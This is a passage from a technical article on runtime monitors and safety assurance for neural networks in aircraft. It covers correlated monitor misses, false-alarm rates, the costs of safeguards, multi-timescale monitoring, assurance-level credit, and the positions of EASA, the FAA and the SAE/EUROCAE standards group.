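Five of the classes have at least one safeguard that catches most of their faults. Coding errors have no such safeguard, but engineers can find many of them before flight with conventional reviews and tests. Learned errors inside the domain also have no such safeguard, and engineers can't find many of them with those reviews and tests.

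The hardest of these to detect is a plausible, constant error, such as when the network mistakes the taxiway for the runway from the first image onward. Only a source that locates the runway in another way, such as a satellite position compared with an airfield map, would reveal it.

One weak row can dominate the result for the whole system. As an illustration, suppose the runway finder produces wrong positions at the rates below, and all the layers together catch the shares shown.

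| Cause | Wrong outputs per hour | Share caught | Undetected per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults | 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Corrupted data | 10⁻⁴ | 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Sensor faults | 10⁻⁵ | 95% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned errors | 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Learned errors make up 99% of undetected faults. Catching all the other faults would lower the undetected total by only 1.4%, while catching 90% of learned errors instead of 50% would lower it by almost 80%.

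### When monitors miss the same faults

If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the misses are not independent, the pair can miss anywhere from 0 to 10%. For example, 1,000 faults might include 900 hardware faults and 100 learned errors. If both monitors catch all the hardware faults but none of the learned errors, the pair misses 10%. If one misses only the learned errors and the other misses only 100 of the hardware faults, the pair misses none.

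Most real pairs lie in between. Suppose a share s of all faults escapes every monitor for a common reason, and the remaining misses are independent. Two monitors then miss

s + (1 − s) · q², where q = (0.1 − s)/(1 − s).

This value of q keeps each monitor's own miss rate at 10%. For three monitors, q³ replaces q².

| Faults that escape every monitor | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three monitors |
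|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a common share of 5%, the third monitor is nearly worthless.

A shared sensor can create such a common share. If a terrain check and a geofence both use the same satellite receiver and its reported position is 200 metres off, both may accept a path that crosses the fence and hits a hill. A shared processor instead sets a minimum miss rate for the pair. If it is down, unnoticed, for one hour in 10,000, the pair misses at least one fault in 10,000, however good the two programs are. The minimum is higher if the decision function runs on the same processor, because the fault that spoils its output may also stop both monitors. Shared requirements can be worse still, because if they don't mention power lines, neither monitor checks for them and the pair misses every path into one.

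Engineers therefore have to test both monitors on the same network errors and count how many both miss. To show with 95% confidence that both monitors miss less than 1% of the network's errors, they need about 300 independent errors without a joint miss. If the network is wrong on one image in 1,000, finding 300 errors takes about 300,000 labelled images.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a decision function makes an error in 1 decision per 1,000, and a monitor detects 90% of errors but rejects 1% of correct outputs. In 100,000 decisions, the function makes 100 errors, and the monitor raises an alarm for 90 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 correct outputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

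Better detection hardly changes this. Even if the monitor caught all 100 errors, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%. Improving the decision function would lower it, so a larger share of the monitor's interventions would be needless. With one error per 10,000 decisions, less than 1% of the alarms would be real.

Adding a second monitor with the same rates forces the designer to choose between two rules. The figures assume independence and cover 100,000 decisions.

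| Rule | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two monitors, either can raise the alarm | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Two monitors, both must agree | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The right rule depends on what happens after an alarm. With 999 false alarms for every 90 real ones, switching is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong output is more than 11 times as harmful as a needless switch. Discarding one of the ten images taken each second does almost no harm, so either monitor can be allowed to trigger it alone. A go-around uses fuel and carries its own risks, so the designer may want to require that both monitors agree, or that one of them keeps raising the alarm for a set period, called a persistence time. At ten decisions a second, a 1% false-alarm rate without such a delay would cause about 360 needless switches an hour.

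### What each safeguard costs

The figures in this table come from the experiments and worked examples for each safeguard. These involve different hardware, so the figures show only rough proportions.

| Safeguard | Computing | Weight | Delay before an alarm | Effect on availability | Certification effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tests | One image slot per reference image | None | Until the next test | Nuisance failures shut down healthy equipment | Low, with new stored answers after retraining |
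| Integrity checks | About 1% for matrix sums, 12.5% more memory | Very little | One image, or 10 s for all the weights | Few false alarms | Low, because the methods are established |
| Redundancy | Two or three times as much | Extra computers, cameras and wiring | The persistence time, such as 0.5 s | Three channels raise it, a command/monitor pair lowers it | High: every channel, plus evidence of independence |
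| Domain bounds | Very little | None, unless a condition needs a new sensor | One image to 2 s | Limits on conditions and images cost one runway detector a third of its correct answers | Moderate: a reason for every limit |
| Reduced model | Little, such as 120 operations per update | None, unless the model needs a new sensor | Seconds for a drift, none for a proposed path | Needless take-overs, about two an hour in one set of light-aircraft flights | Moderate to high: proof that the error limit holds everywhere |

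Redundancy is the only safeguard that always adds much weight. If a camera and its computer weigh 4 kilograms, carrying three sets instead of one reduces the payload by 8 kilograms and requires more power and cooling. Integrity checks catch the most for the resources they use, but putting more resources into them does nothing about learned errors.

Certification effort is the hardest burden to predict. Current practice is based on the assumption that a monitor takes far less effort to build and assure than the function it checks. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues doubt that this holds for learned functions. A monitor may have to switch to the backup in conditions where the network performs badly, so engineers need a reliable list of those conditions. That list comes from the network's development, which may follow a less rigorous process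 than the monitor requires.

Shared software can also raise the cost. Many networks need a conventional program to resize and normalise each image. If the monitor uses that program's output, the program must meet the monitor's assurance level. If the monitor uses the raw images, engineers have to build part of the processing twice and keep the two versions consistent.

### Watching the present, the near past and the near future

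A designer can also combine monitors that cover different spans of time. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, start from the observation that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident, because designers of critical systems remove single points of failure. An error that persists is more dangerous, since another fault may occur before it ends. They propose three monitors that can use the function's inputs, outputs and internal values:

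| Monitor | What it detects | Example in the runway finder, with a limit of 10 m from the centreline |
|---|---|---|
| Present time | A value outside its limits now | The position is 12 m to the right |
| Near past | A pattern over recent outputs | The position swings between 4 m left and 4 m right several times |
| Near future | A trend that will soon break a limit | The position is 6 m to the right and moves outwards at 2 m a second |

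In the last example, the aircraft would reach the limit in (10 − 6)/2 = 2 seconds, so the backup can start before the violation. Predicting violations this way causes more false alarms, because noise in successive positions can look like a trend. Measuring over a longer period reduces them but delays the alarm.

Kaakai and Raffi also list design principles from Confiance.ai, a French research programme whose members include Airbus, Thales and Renault:

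- The monitor should detect all anomalies while keeping false alarms to a minimum.
- Its sophistication should match how critical the function is.
- It should manage complexity and performance intelligently.
- It should not share a dangerous failure mode with the function.
- It should not itself endanger the system's safety or security.

The first principle contains the conflict that the false-alarm arithmetic shows, and the paper doesn't say how to resolve it. The advice on complexity is too vague to guide a designer. The other three principles can become checkable requirements, such as a separate power supply for the monitor.

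The only test used a neural network that helps Renault operators judge photographs of rear-axle welds. The team degraded images step by step, found the levels of brightness and blur at which the network's performance dropped sharply, and set the monitor's limits there. LNE, a French testing laboratory, then evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images.

| Disturbance | Share of disturbed images detected | Share of alarms that were right |
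|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% |
| Too dark | 99% | 79% |
| Too bright | 100% | 75% |

The monitor missed few disturbed images, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. Kaakai and Raffi say this false-alarm rate needs to fall. LNE counted an alarm as right if the image had a medium or strong disturbance, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld. The results therefore measure how well the monitor recognises disturbed images, which is easier than recognising the network's errors. The test covered only the present-time monitor because the other two were still in development, so it gives no evidence for the main idea of combining timescales.

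The share of alarms that are correct would probably fall in service. If half of the test images were disturbed, the figures for vertical blur imply that the monitor rejected 42% of the undisturbed ones. On a production line where one image in 100 is blurred, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. The real share may be higher, because LNE counted slightly disturbed images as undisturbed, and those may have caused most of the false alarms.

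### How far a monitor may lower the assurance level

Regulators *credit* a monitor when they accept a lower assurance level for the function it monitors because the monitor is there. Aviation has long done this with conventional software. According to Fenn and colleagues, if a wrong output could be catastrophic, a designer can typically build a simple monitor to DAL A and the complex function to DAL C. If the design includes a backup, the designer builds that to DAL A as well.

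When the monitor, switch and backup need DAL A, current processes attach three conditions:

- The function must still reach at least DAL C, and the designer may take the credit only once. Someone who has already lowered the level of the whole landing system because a second system can also land the aircraft can't lower the runway finder's level again because of its monitor.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the function in all operating conditions.
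- No failure of the function may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think that designers can meet the condition on monitor failure by separating the two components, but say it is unclear whether a learned function can meet the other two conditions. Even DAL C is difficult, because some of the usual evidence loses its meaning. Engineers normally measure coverage, which is how much of a program their tests exercise. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that almost every input to a neural network exercises every part of it, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

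The detection condition is even stricter, and a monitor that catches 90% of learned errors fails it. Such a monitor reduces the rate of undetected errors by a factor of only 10. In the severity table, the permitted failure rates corresponding to DAL A and DAL C are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, a factor of 10,000 apart. The comparison is rough because assurance levels are not failure rates, but it suggests that the traditional credit would be far too large for a runway finder's monitor.

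### The positions of EASA, the FAA and the standards group

| Body | Latest documents | Status | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Concept Paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance for early applications | No learned components at DAL A or B for now |
| EASA | Proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Comments closed in March 2026, replies pending in September | General requirements for AI that assists or works with people |
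| EASA | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning |
| FAA | AI safety roadmap, Version I (July 2024) | Strategy, not a rule | Low-criticality uses first, run-time assurance as a research topic |
| SAE and EUROCAE | ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft opened for comment in August 2025, publication planned for June 2026 | DAL C and D only in the first edition |

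EASA is the strictest about credit. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, report that the agency will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, with no learned component at DAL A or B. It also allows no reduction in a learned component's DAL merely because the component is part of a larger system. On a strict reading, a path generator whose failure could be catastrophic would count as DAL A even with a DAL A monitor around it, and EASA would reject it. On a looser reading, developers could assign the path generator DAL C from the start on the basis of the architecture, and the ban would apply only to later reductions. The monitor would earn credit only on the looser reading.

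EASA values monitors as extra protection. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the agency is exploring them as a means of compliance, and that it expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the assurance effort should match the risk and the reliance on the AI system. It said AI tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. That resembles the argument for a monitor, but the statement concerns tools, and a runtime monitor seldom verifies an output fully.

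None of EASA's material yet sets binding rules for a pilotless aircraft. Ryan reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper in the German Aerospace Center's library, notes that EASA's framework sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

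The FAA works case by case, using issue papers to record what it has agreed with each applicant. Its best-known case is a Collins function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a slower algorithm, and the function needs only DAL D because the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network got no relief from the requirements even though it was only one part of the software. We can learn little about monitors from this case because the pilot was the safeguard.

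For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests that DAL D may be enough even for systems that could lead to loss of control, so designers may be able to meet the required level without credit for a monitor. For highly critical learned systems in general, the roadmap estimated in 2024 that internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029.

A joint SAE and EUROCAE standards group is writing the document that both regulators could adopt. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, and it is unclear whether the group met it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the group's members could not agree on guidance for DAL A or B. The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on the development process. It would prefer evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much small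 input changes affect its output. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning, the method Thales used for its drone's path generator, for June 2027.

The FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to harmonise approvals of advanced technologies, as AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports. The agreement may spare manufacturers from certifying the same network twice, but it doesn't settle how much credit a monitor earns towards certification.

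### Whether a trusted monitor can carry the safety case

Some engineers would rest most of the safety case on the monitor and its backup, as ASTM's run-time assurance standard does. They argue that testing can't show that a network is reliable enough, but engineers can specify and verify a simple monitor, and even prove it correct. Fenn and colleagues accept that there is compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation.

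Others, including Brat and Pai, hold that the learned function must itself be assured. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. One answer is that the backup doesn't have to complete the mission, but this answer holds only if the backup is safe for as long as the aircraft needs it. The FAA also asks how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee, and whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly.

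Monitors can also be hard to assure. Many that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they need the same kind of assurance as the function they monitor. Monitors for familiar inputs that the network gets wrong are hard even to specify, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are. If several monitors and backups conflict, the logic that chooses among them under uncertainty may become as hard to assure as the original function. Fenn and colleagues are more hopeful when that logic can be stated precisely, because engineers may then be able to verify it mathematically.

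The two sides also differ over sensors. Separate sensors make the monitor more independent, but Jha and colleagues argue, in a 2020 proposal that Fenn and colleagues discuss, that the main function will always have better sensors. They would let the monitor build its own model of the surroundings from the main function's inputs. This gives the monitor better information, but a single sensor fault can then affect both components.

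Much of the disagreement disappears once the decision function is specified. A conventional program can check a path, so most of the safety argument for the path generator can rest on the monitor, provided that the monitor's position and obstacle data are sound and it doesn't have to override the path generator too often. There is no such simple check for the runway finder. Unless another sensor supplies the position, the safety of the landing depends on the network, and even a monitor built to DAL A would have too little information to check it.
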